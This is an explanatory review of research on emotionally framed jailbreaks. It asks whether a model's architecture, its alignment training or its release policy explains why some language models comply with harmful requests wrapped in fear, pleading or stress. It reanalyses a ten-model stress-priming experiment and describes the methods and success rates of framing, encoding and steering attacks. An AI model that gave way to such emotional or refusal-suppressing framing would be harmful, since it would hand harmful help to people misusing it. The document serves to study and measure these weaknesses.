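# What makes language models vulnerable to emotionally framed jailbreak prompts: architecture, alignment training or release policy

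## What an emotionally framed jailbreak is and how resistance is measured

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks rely on technical tricks such as unusual encodings. Emotionally framed jailbreaks add fear, distress, guilt or affection to a harmful request, and some models then comply even though they refuse the same request in plain language. Other models' responses hardly change. Researchers have offered three broad explanations for the difference: the design and size of the network, the training that taught it to refuse, and the developer's decision to publish the model or offer it only as a service.

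### Where refusal comes from

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by international experts, divides a model's development into stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but does not consistently refuse harmful requests. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the rest. Alignment training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

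Before release, developers usually build the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may also include service-side safeguards, which are filters and monitors that run outside the model and can block a harmful prompt or reply. Users often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

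The refusals that alignment training produces are in the model's weights. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. They found a set of directions associated with refusing in its activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the model reads a prompt. They then used activation steering, which meant adding a push along those directions while the model ran, with no outside filter. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 18% to 33%, and a push the other way cut them to 4%.

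### The candidate causes

Architecture means the design of the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of the input against each other, but they vary in the type of attention and in how much of the network they use at once. A dense model uses all its parameters for every piece of text, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each piece through a few of its many sub-networks. Size, the number of parameters, is separate from architecture, since developers often build one design at many sizes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, for example, runs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

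Alignment training can vary while architecture and size stay fixed. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining text and post-training recipe apart from safety. One version learned to refuse, and the other learned "safe completion", which aims at the most helpful answer within safety limits. Any difference in behaviour between the two should therefore come from the safety training. The researchers also compared two finished products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in architecture, training data and general ability as well. Most comparisons between models also involve several differences at once, which makes the effect of safety training harder to isolate.

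Release policy is the developer's choice about how to distribute a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. A proprietary model is one that users can reach only through its developer's service. "Open-weight" therefore describes how people get a model, not how its developer trained it. Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer can release a proprietary model's weights later but cannot take back published weights. Releasing the weights does not change them, so the model remains equally disposed to refuse the same prompt run with the same settings.

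Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the model, and anyone with the skill and computing power can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. That is a serious route to misuse, but it is different from persuading an unmodified model to comply.

Release policy could still affect emotional jailbreaks indirectly. A developer who expects to lose control of the weights may train the model differently, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list training data and training algorithms among the areas where open-weight safety has unsolved problems. Service-side safeguards can also distort comparisons between open-weight and proprietary models. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, hosted the open-weight models themselves and reached proprietary ones through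 the providers' interfaces. If a provider filtered prompts or replies, the filter's effect was included in the proprietary model's score, while the open-weight models were tested without a provider's filter.

### Four kinds of emotional framing

The published experiments put emotion in different places. The table shows three of these placements using the same harmless question, how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. The fourth uses a different example because it needs something for the model to resist.

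| Framing | What the experimenter changes | Harmless illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional priming | Emotional text goes into the context, apart from the request | A story about a hurricane comes first; the user then asks the plain question |
| Emotional expression | The user's feelings go next to an unchanged request | "I feel awful and my hands are shaking. How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?" |
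| Emotional rewriting | The request itself takes on an emotional tone | "Please, I'm terrified Mum will see this, how can I save her tablecloth from red wine?" |
| Social pressure | The user works on the model, often over several turns | A user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and gets angrier with each reply |

*FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used priming by putting stressful stories in the system prompt, the text a deployer places before a conversation. Miao and colleagues studied emotional expression by adding a first-person statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests. Panda and Rai rewrote harmful requests in eleven styles, including fearful, pleading, compassionate and threatening ones. Two studies examined social pressure. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) sent sixty models the same four escalating messages in each scene. *Persuading Large Language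 Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) applied classic principles of persuasion to three reasoning models.

There are good reasons to expect a model to resist one of these methods and give way to another. Priming leaves the harmful request worded as it might have been in safety training, so a model that learned to refuse that wording should still refuse. Rewriting changes the wording and can also change the apparent intent, because a frightened person who asks about a danger sounds like someone who wants protection from it.

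Emotional expression gives the model information about the user, and alignment training may teach the model to respond to that information separately from the request. In one of Miao and colleagues' cases, Llama-3.1-8B explained how to plot a story about a deception when the user claimed to feel calm, but refused and suggested a mental health professional when the user claimed to feel distressed.

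When a user applies social pressure over several turns, the context also includes the model's own earlier replies. Studies of this kind of pressure often measure failure differently, too. Parikh counts a model as folding if it gives up its position on any turn, whether that position is a multiplication fact or a refusal to write a doctor's note for a sick day the user never took. Holding firm on arithmetic is some evidence of steadiness, but it doesn't directly measure how a model responds to dangerous requests.

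### Counting successes

Resistance is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive harmful help. A person, a simple search for tell-tale phrases, or another language model judges which replies count. Panda and Rai used GPT-4.1 as the judge and checked it against two human raters on 400 replies. GPT-4.1 matched the human labels in 92.5% of cases, missed harmful help in 6.0% and flagged a harmless reply as harmful in 1.5%.

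Error rates like these matter most when harmful help is rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected reading is

$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

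If a judge catches 90% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flags 2% of failed attempts, a true success rate of 1% is measured as 2.9%, and a true rate of 2% as 3.8%. The measured rate rises by about 30% when the true rate doubles.

A judge can also make different kinds of mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful help half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but because its mistakes differ, the measured rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. They also cite a real case in which judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

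The number of tries per request matters at least as much. Some studies take one reply per request, while others allow many and count the attack as successful if any reply is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and its rival one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

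Panda and Rai's headline result, a rise of up to 57 percentage points, should probably be discounted in the same way. On requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, their natural-sounding rewrites have an average ASR of about 36% across the sixteen models, but no single style exceeds 13.8%. Most likely, a request counted as broken if any of the eleven styles broke it, whereas the plain wording was tried only once. The rise still indicates what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it overstates the effect of adding fear to a prompt.

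Studies then use several scales to report the effect of emotion. A difference in percentage points subtracts one rate from the other. A relative increase divides that difference by the starting rate. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in the other, where an event with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| ASR without emotion | ASR with emotion | Percentage points | Relative increase | Odds ratio |
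| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | +1 | 100% | 2.02 |
| 10% | 15% | +5 | 50% | 1.59 |

The model in the lower row gives fifty additional harmful answers per thousand requests, against ten for the model in the upper row, but the upper model has the larger relative change. This also happens with real models. Kuznetsov and colleagues' stress stories added 2.25 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.40 for Mistral-Medium-3.1, but the odds ratios were 1.38 and 2.66. Either model can therefore be called "most vulnerable", depending on the scale. Percentage points are better for measuring how much harm reaches the world. Odds ratios are usually better for studying what makes refusals fail, because they allow for different starting rates, but they are very noisy when those rates are low. With 500 requests per condition, a rise from 1% to 2% means going from five harmful replies to ten,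 and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 6.

ASR also doesn't measure whether a model answers harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero. Miao and colleagues therefore track both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it fails to answer harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

### Why safety training fails

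Later work on why jailbreaks succeed often starts from the explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, with replies labelled by hand. On 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing, GPT-4 answered 3% when asked plainly and Claude answered none. When each request was tried with 28 different attacks, at least one attack succeeded for every request on both models. This result counts the best of 28 attempts per request, not the success rate of a single attack. The paper proposes two reasons why jailbreaks succeed.

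Competing objectives is the idea that developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and that these goals can conflict. A prompt can exploit this by making a refusal go against the model's training to follow instructions. In one test, GPT-4 gave harmful help on 25% of requests when instructions ruled out the usual forms of refusal, and on none when the experimenters reversed those instructions.

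Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 answered some harmful requests written in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, which made the more capable model more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would solve neither problem. They also found that targeted training protects narrowly, since Claude resisted every role-play attack they tried but was still vulnerable to other kinds. They could confirm their explanation only indirectly because they had no access to the models' training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques.

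The two ideas lead to different predictions about emotional text. If objectives compete, distress works because it strengthens the model's tendency to help. Pleading and fear should then work better than anger, and emotion tied to the request should work better than unrelated emotion. If generalization is the problem, emotional text works because safety training contained little of it. Calm but equally unfamiliar text should then work about as well, and, as Kuznetsov and colleagues note, adding emotional examples to safety training should reduce the effect. Emotional text is less like encoded text than it seems, though, because it is common in pretraining data and in ordinary chats. Outsiders also seldom know how much of it a developer's safety training includes. Panda and Rai suggest that most safety training targets neutral phrasing, but they infer this from how models behave.

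The results by style don't fit neatly with either competing objectives or mismatched generalization. On HarmBench, fearful rewrites succeeded 13.2% of the time and threatening ones 2.8%, much as competing objectives would suggest. But competing objectives would also suggest that pleading works best, and pleading succeeded only 4.7% of the time. The most effective style was curiosity, which involves no distress, at 13.8%. Mismatched generalization can explain the low rate for threats if safety training includes many hostile prompts, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

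Both ideas attribute the weakness to how safety training relates to the rest of a model's training, and neither depends on the weights being published. All three models that Wei and colleagues jailbroke were proprietary.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of three open-weight models for two dimensions psychologists use to describe feeling: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. They propose that words which typically open a refusal, such as "sorry", lie in a different emotional region from words which open a helpful answer, such as "sure", so a shift in emotional tone changes which kind of word the model produces first. When they steered towards high arousal, refusals on HarmBench fell from 87% to 5%; steering towards calm raised refusals on other test sets. This would mean that agitation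 itself weakens refusal, whatever the user is agitated about. However, they steered the models by changing the activations directly, and a prompt may shift them much less.

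## The ten-model stress experiment

Kuznetsov and colleagues gave the same emotional priming to five open-weight and five proprietary models, so their experiment bears directly on whether release policy explains the differences. They posted it as a preprint in April 2026, and Miao and colleagues were still citing it as a preprint in November. The paper concludes that architecture and alignment procedure seem to matter more than whether the weights are public. Its results show that stress affects proprietary models too, but they are much weaker evidence about architecture or alignment training, and about which models resist stress.

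### Thirteen texts and 520 requests

The system prompt contained a text of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the user's message was a harmful request. Five of the texts are first-person accounts of danger: a combat ambush, a desert patrol, a hurricane, a home invasion and a highway collision. Six are relaxation exercises, such as imagining a tropical beach. The two neutral texts cover two-chamber legislatures and vacuum cleaner instructions. As a baseline, each model also responded to every request without a system prompt.

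The five stress texts are trauma stories from *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025), which gave GPT-4 a human anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. GPT-4's average score rose from 30.8 to 67.8 after it read the stories. The original was a military story used in training psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-4 drafted the other four as variations on it, and two senior researchers edited the drafts to match in style and length. The five texts are therefore versions of one story, and the evidence that they are stressful comes from one model's questionnaire answers.

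The harmful requests were the 520 in AdvBench, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced. They are direct instructions to do something harmful, of a kind that most aligned models refuse. Kuznetsov and colleagues call them jailbreak prompts but sent them unaltered. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, point out that AdvBench requests are far blunter than those of real attackers and often make the bad intent explicit. In their tests, ten models gave harmful help on an average of only 3.86% of the requests. An experiment with these requests therefore starts with a failure rate close to zero, and most of its comparisons depend on small numbers of failures.

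Kuznetsov and colleagues ran the open-weight models on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the card can hold at most about 24 billion parameters, so every open-weight model in the study is fairly small. They accessed the proprietary models through the providers' services. Each model replied once to each combination of text and request, at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words. The thirteen texts and the baseline produced 72,800 replies, and longer versions of nine of the texts brought the total to 119,600.

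The judge was a classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. It was given the request and the reply but not the story, and it counted only unambiguous harmful help as a success. Its developers found that it performed about as well as GPT-4 against human labels. But *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on AdvBench replies with similarly low success rates, the classifier missed 21 of 48 successes and wrongly counted 6 failures as successes.

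### How much stress mattered

| Context | Replies | Harmful replies | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No system prompt | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral text | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxation text | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stress text | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Stress multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by 1.67 compared with neutral text (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 1.99). The paper's headline figure is a relative increase of 65.2%. In absolute terms, stress added about ten harmful replies per thousand requests, and the models still refused more than 97% of the time.

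Relaxation made no detectable difference (p = 0.84). This counts against the simple form of mismatched generalization, which predicts that calm but equally unfamiliar text should work about as well as distressing text. A narrower version could still hold, in which refusal fails to carry over specifically to distressing contexts. Kuznetsov and colleagues also suggest that frightening text may shift a model's attention towards threats and immediate action and away from whether a request is appropriate, but they didn't look inside the models to check.

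They then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of harmful help while the others stay fixed. With $p$ as the probability of harmful help, the fullest version has roughly this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_{\text{context}} + c_{\text{length}} + d_{\text{model}}$$

In a regression without the model term, stress had an odds ratio ($e$ raised to the power of the coefficient) of 1.65 against neutral text. The longer versions had an odds ratio of 0.98 against the brief ones (interval 0.90 to 1.07). Length therefore doesn't explain the stress effect, though the study had no long neutral text for a direct comparison.

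With model identity added, the odds ratio for stress was 1.37 (1.07 to 1.75). This regression compares stress with no system prompt, whereas the earlier one compared it with neutral text, so the lower figure does not by itself show that differences between models had inflated the earlier one. In the same regression, neutral text has an odds ratio of 0.89, so the odds ratio for stress against neutral text is still $1.37/0.89 \approx 1.54$. The paper reports that this regression used 59,800 replies, which is exactly the number from the five open-weight models (5 models × 520 requests × 23 contexts). The adjustment for model identity therefore appears to leave out the proprietary models.

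### Model by model

The next table ranks the ten models by odds ratio. The paper gives the changes and odds ratios but few of the underlying counts, so the counts here are the whole numbers that fit those figures. They add up to the published totals of 164 and 679. Each model gave 1,040 replies after neutral text and 2,600 after stress text.

| Model | Access | ASR, no system prompt | Harmful replies, neutral | Harmful replies, stress | Change in points | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
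| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Open-weight | 2.12% | 13 (1.25%) | 98 (3.77%) | +2.52 | 3.09 (1.73–5.54) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.1 | Proprietary | 1.54% | 9 (0.87%) | 59 (2.27%) | +1.40 | 2.66 (1.31–5.38) |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Proprietary | 0.38% | 2 (0.19%) | 11 (0.42%) | +0.23 | 2.21 (0.49–9.96) |
| Gemini-3-flash | Proprietary | 0.77% | 8 (0.77%) | 43 (1.65%) | +0.88 | 2.17 (1.02–4.63) |
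| Command-R7B | Open-weight | 0.96% | 19 (1.83%) | 82 (3.15%) | +1.33 | 1.75 (1.06–2.90) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Proprietary | 1.54% | 16 (1.54%) | 65 (2.50%) | +0.96 | 1.64 (0.95–2.85) |
| GPT-5-mini | Proprietary | 0.19% | 2 (0.19%) | 7 (0.27%) | +0.08 | 1.40 (0.29–6.75) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight | 7.12% | 67 (6.44%) | 226 (8.69%) | +2.25 | 1.38 (1.04–1.83) |
| Gemma-3-12B | Open-weight | 3.46% | 26 (2.50%) | 84 (3.23%) | +0.73 | 1.30 (0.83–2.03) |
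| Phi-4 | Open-weight | 0.00% | 2 (0.19%) | 4 (0.15%) | −0.04 | 0.80 (0.15–4.37) |

For five models the interval excludes 1, which the paper calls "significant vulnerability". Three are open-weight and two, Mistral-Medium-3.1 and Gemini-3-flash, are proprietary. Phi-4, which is open-weight, showed no effect. Kuznetsov and colleagues infer from these exceptions that access alone doesn't determine vulnerability and that architecture and alignment procedure appear to matter more. They add that safety training may give GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Grok-4.1-fast partial resistance to emotional manipulation.

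The evidence for the two proprietary exceptions is reasonably good. Gemini-3-flash's interval only just excludes 1, but harmful replies also rose across the proprietary group as a whole, so keeping the weights private clearly doesn't prevent the effect. The inference that architecture and alignment matter is much weaker. The experiment neither varied nor measured either one, and its description of the models gives only the provider and the means of access. Architecture and alignment are inferred by elimination because access doesn't explain everything, but model size and any filters the providers were running could also explain the remaining differences.

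### Open-weight and proprietary models compared

Kuznetsov and colleagues report the rates for the two kinds of access but no odds ratios. The odds ratios and other recalculations in the rest of this section are new and use only their published figures.

| Group | Neutral | Stress | Change in points | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five open-weight models | 127 of 5,200 (2.44%) | 494 of 13,000 (3.80%) | +1.36 | 1.58 (1.29–1.92) |
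| The same without Llama-3.1-8B | 60 of 4,160 (1.44%) | 268 of 10,400 (2.58%) | +1.13 | 1.81 (1.36–2.40) |
| Five proprietary models | 37 of 5,200 (0.71%) | 185 of 13,000 (1.42%) | +0.71 | 2.01 (1.41–2.87) |

Dividing the odds under stress by the odds after neutral text gives

$$\mathrm{OR}_{\text{open}} = \frac{494/12{,}506}{127/5{,}073} \approx 1.58, \qquad \mathrm{OR}_{\text{proprietary}} = \frac{185/12{,}815}{37/5{,}163} \approx 2.01.$$

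The open-weight models fail more often in both contexts, and stress raises their failure rates by more percentage points. In that sense, the largest effects are concentrated in open-weight models, as stated in the paper's abstract. But stress multiplies the odds of failure more in the proprietary models, which have three of the four largest odds ratios.

These results do not establish that proprietary models are more sensitive to stress. Their odds ratio is 1.28 times that of open-weight models, but the interval of 0.85 to 1.92 is quite consistent with equal sensitivity. When the comparison is with no system prompt, the odds ratios are closer, at 1.41 for open-weight models and 1.62 for proprietary ones. The experiment does not show that refusals give way more readily under stress in open-weight models, which is the pattern a release-policy explanation would most need.

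Much of the difference in failure level between the open-weight and proprietary models comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which produced 67 of the 127 open-weight failures after neutral text and 226 of the 494 under stress. Without it, the gap between the groups shrinks from 1.73 points to 0.73 after neutral text, and from 2.38 to 1.15 under stress. But removing only the worst open-weight model slightly favors that group. Removing Grok-4.1-fast, the worst proprietary model, as well leaves a gap of 1.42 points under stress, about 60% of the original.

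So some gap between open-weight and proprietary models probably remains. Under stress, Command-R7B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each fail more often than any proprietary model, while Phi-4 fails less often than every proprietary model. But the sample is only ten models, and the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant in a rank test that treats each model as one observation (p ≈ 0.15). Even a clear difference could partly reflect model size, because the open-weight models all had to fit on one graphics card.

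### Whether any model resisted stress

Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave two harmful replies after neutral text and eleven under stress, where about five would have been expected if stress made no difference. Its odds ratio of 2.21 is the third highest of the ten, but the paper counts it among the models that may resist because the interval, 0.49 to 9.96, includes 1. The interval is so wide that stress could slightly strengthen the model's refusals or weaken them far more than it weakens Qwen3-8B's. With two failures after neutral text, the interval would have excluded 1 only if the model had failed at least 22 times under stress, which is more than four times the neutral rate. The experiment would therefore usually have missed a real doubling of the failure rate.

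The same goes for GPT-5-mini and for Phi-4, the paper's main example of a resistant open-weight model. Phi-4 gave four harmful replies under stress, compared with the five expected from its neutral rate, so the apparent absence of an effect is based on a difference of one reply. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, explains that a non-significant result is not evidence that there is no effect. Claiming resistance would require an interval narrow enough to rule out effects large enough to matter. The intervals for Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5-mini and Phi-4 all include both 1 and Qwen3-8B's value of 3.09.

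Phi-4 gave four harmful replies in 2,600 under stress, so its failure rate under stress on these requests is very unlikely to exceed 0.4%, far below the rates of Gemini-3-flash and Grok-4.1-fast. This shows that a small model with public weights can refuse such requests about as reliably as the best proprietary models in the study. However, Phi-4 failed only six times in total, which is too few to tell whether stress changes its failure rate.

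Grok-4.1-fast is listed as possibly resistant because its interval begins at 0.95, just below 1. Yet it failed often, 16 times after neutral text and 65 times under stress, and its odds ratio of 1.64 is almost exactly the average for all ten models. Llama-3.1-8B has a smaller odds ratio, 1.38, but is listed as vulnerable because it failed so often that its interval is narrow. Sorting the models this way makes an error described by Gelman (2005), since a significant effect and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other. The "five of ten models" result therefore depends partly on which models failed often enough for the effect to be measured.

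A better question is whether the ten odds ratios differ by more than chance would produce. Cochran's $Q$ tests this by adding up the squared distances of the models' log odds ratios from their weighted average:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\left(\ln \mathrm{OR}_i - \overline{\ln \mathrm{OR}}\right)^2$$

Each weight $w_i$ is one over the squared standard error, so models with many failures count for more. The weighted average corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.64. If all ten models shared that value, we would expect $Q$ to be around 9, and the observed value is about 10.3 (p ≈ 0.33). The experiment therefore gives no clear sign that stress affects some models more strongly than others. The models may still differ, since a test with this few failures would miss moderate differences, but the experiment doesn't securely establish a difference that architecture, training or release policy could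 explain.

The per-model estimates also depend heavily on the baseline. When the baseline is no system prompt instead of neutral text, Qwen3-8B's odds ratio falls from 3.09 to 1.81 and Mistral-Medium-3.1's from 2.66 to 1.49, while Command-R7B's rises from 1.75 to 3.35, the highest of the ten. Neutral text is the better control because it also puts a system prompt of similar length before the request. But the ranking changes so much between the two baselines that it is a poor guide to the properties of individual models.

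### Questionnaire scores and harmful replies

Kuznetsov and colleagues also tried to measure the state that each text induced. They used five psychological questionnaires: three on anxiety, depression and stress overload, one on momentary anxiety, and one on "sense of coherence", a form of resilience for which a high score means less distress. They didn't ask the models to fill them in. They built a question with a candidate answer, such as "never" or "always", and read off the probability that the model assigned to the answer. For an answer of $k$ tokens this is the product of the token probabilities,

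$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(t_j \mid \text{context}, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

Answers counted positively if they indicated a frequent symptom and negatively if they indicated a rare one. The researchers added up the items and put all scores on a common scale. The method needs token probabilities, which they could obtain only for the five open-weight models, so the proprietary models have no questionnaire results.

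Across the 22 texts, counting brief and long versions separately, every questionnaire had an absolute correlation with ASR of at least 0.70. The depression questionnaire, PHQ-9, had the strongest, at 0.755. In regressions on individual replies that controlled for model identity, a PHQ-9 score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.195 times the odds of harmful help, and a sense-of-coherence score one standard deviation higher with 0.827 times the odds. Kuznetsov and colleagues take this as evidence that the induced state, and not only the label "stress", predicts failure.

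The published scores for each text don't support that reading. Of the 22 texts, the ten stress texts have high distress scores and high ASR, and the other twelve have low values of both, so any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with ASR. The correlation between PHQ-9 and ASR is about −0.12 within the ten stress texts and about −0.26 within the other twelve. Within each group, then, PHQ-9 scores don't help predict harmful replies. The regressions on individual replies don't resolve this, because they used the questionnaire scores in place of the stress, relaxation and neutral labels, not alongside them.

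The most distressing of the five stress stories had the lowest ASR, although more distressing texts should cause more failures if distress is the cause. This military story produced the highest anxiety score, 77.2, when Ben-Zion and colleagues gave it to GPT-4, and the highest stress-overload score in the ten-model study. Its ASR averaged 3.04% across its two versions, against 4.37% for the ambush story. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that a combination of high anxiety and high depression matters more than intensity of stress, but in their own data the military story scores slightly higher than the ambush story on both. The longer stress texts were also no more effective than the brief ones, with an average ASR of 3.55% against 3.80%. Some of the variation between stories is surely noise, since a rate near 3.7% from 2,600 replies has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

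There is also some doubt about what the scores measure. The ten-model study adapts its method from *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models* (2024), in which Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues tested it on 88 models. They found that raw probabilities mostly reflect how common the words are. In their worked example, a model gave "frequently" a score of about 0.87 whether the sentence was about people who disappointed the speaker or people who helped. They therefore normalised the scores twice, across the wordings and across the answers. The ten-model study describes only raw probabilities, put on a common scale at the end. Comparing the same items after different texts removes part of the problem, but a frightening story may make fearful words more likely to follow without any deeper change in the model. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the scores as semantic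 alignment with emotional concepts and do not claim that the models feel anything.

### What five stories can support

The overall stress effect is better supported than the differences between models, but its confidence interval is narrower than the design justifies. The usual formula treats the 26,000 replies under stress as independent, but they come from the same 520 requests, sent to ten models after five stories. Many of the requests are also close copies of each other. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench entries are nearly identical to another entry at a similarity threshold of 0.95. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, standard errors that allow for repeated items can be over three times as large as those from the usual formula. If an increase that large applied here, the interval for the overall odds ratio would run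 from about 1.0 to 2.8.

That is probably too pessimistic. Every request appears after both neutral and stress texts, so a request that easily succeeds raises both rates and its effect largely cancels out. The effects of the texts don't cancel this way, because each context had its own texts, so it makes sense to treat the text as the unit. On the open-weight models, the five brief stress texts had ASRs between 3.23% and 4.19%, all higher than those of the eight brief neutral and relaxation texts, which ranged from 1.96% to 2.73%. If the labels had nothing to do with the results, the chance of the five stress texts having the five highest ASRs would be one in 1,287. With only the two neutral texts for comparison, the chance would be one in 21, so the relaxation texts strengthen the evidence considerably.

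This is good evidence that something about the stress texts raises the failure rate, but it doesn't show what. All five texts derive from one story and share its first-person style. They also describe danger or violence, which neither the vacuum-cleaner instructions nor the relaxation exercises do. A calm report of a battle would help separate the effect of violent content from that of distress, and an exciting but happy story would show whether arousal alone raises the failure rate.

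The placement of the text also limits the result, because a distressed person using a chat service normally cannot write the system prompt. When Miao and colleagues put the distress in the user's own message, harmful help stayed near zero on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two of the ten models. Because the requests were so blunt, the experiment measures how often stress makes a model answer a request it would otherwise almost certainly refuse. Stress might have a quite different effect on a disguised request that the model already answers a third of the time.

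## The case that release policy decides

In the ten-model stress experiment, the open-weight models gave harmful help more often than the proprietary ones, although stress multiplied the odds of failure by similar amounts in both groups. Several other tests, nearly all without emotional prompts, have also found that open-weight models refuse less often. A CBS News headline from October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, is typical of public statements that blame release policy. "Manipulation" could mean altering a model's weights or talking an unaltered model into giving harmful help, and emotional jailbreaks do only the second.

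A company that keeps its weights private can screen prompts and replies, watch for suspicious accounts and replace a faulty model. A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards trained into its weights, and the user can alter those. A model offered as a service could therefore be harder to jailbreak than a downloaded copy with identical weights.

Release policy could affect vulnerability in three ways: a downloaded model lacks the safeguards of a hosted service, its users control its weights and output, and developers who publish weights may invest less in safety. Missing safeguards and lower investment could explain why an emotional prompt works, but user control can't, because the prompt requires no access to the weights.

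### Safeguards around the model

Anthropic uses automated systems to screen queries for hacking and biological weapons risks, and it can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review reporting. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

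Filters should arguably resist emotional prompts better than chat models do. A plea may work by strengthening a chat model's trained tendency to help, whereas a filter only classifies text as allowed or blocked. If the filter checks the model's reply, the user's distress may not appear in the text it classifies. A filter could still fail on emotional wording that was rare in its training data.

Suppose a model gives harmful help with probability $p$, and a filter blocks a share $f$ of those replies. The rate that users see is then

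$$p_{\text{service}} = p(1-f).$$

If emotional text raises $p$ from 2% to 4% and the filter blocks 70% of harmful replies in both conditions, the rate of harmful replies that users see rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. The filter reduces the increase from 2 percentage points to 0.6 but barely changes the odds ratio, which falls from 2.04 to 2.01. The proprietary models differed from the open-weight ones in roughly this way in the ten-model experiment. Filters could therefore explain why proprietary models fail less often overall. But better safety training could lower both rates in the same way, so the pattern doesn't show that filters were responsible.

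Published tests make it hard to tell how much protection current filters add. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest description of their use in testing. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government. To measure the capabilities of proprietary US models, it used versions with the service-side safeguards disabled "to reduce refusals". To measure how well the models resisted misuse, it used the public versions, including domain-specific classifiers where the developer had set them up. The safeguards evidently block some requests that the models alone would answer, but CAISI doesn't report refusal rates for the same model with and without them, so its results don't show how many.

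The range of harms that providers screen for probably matters as well. A classifier built to detect biological weapons research may miss a tearful request for help with fraud. The AdvBench requests in the ten-model experiment cover many kinds of crime, some of which providers may screen less closely.

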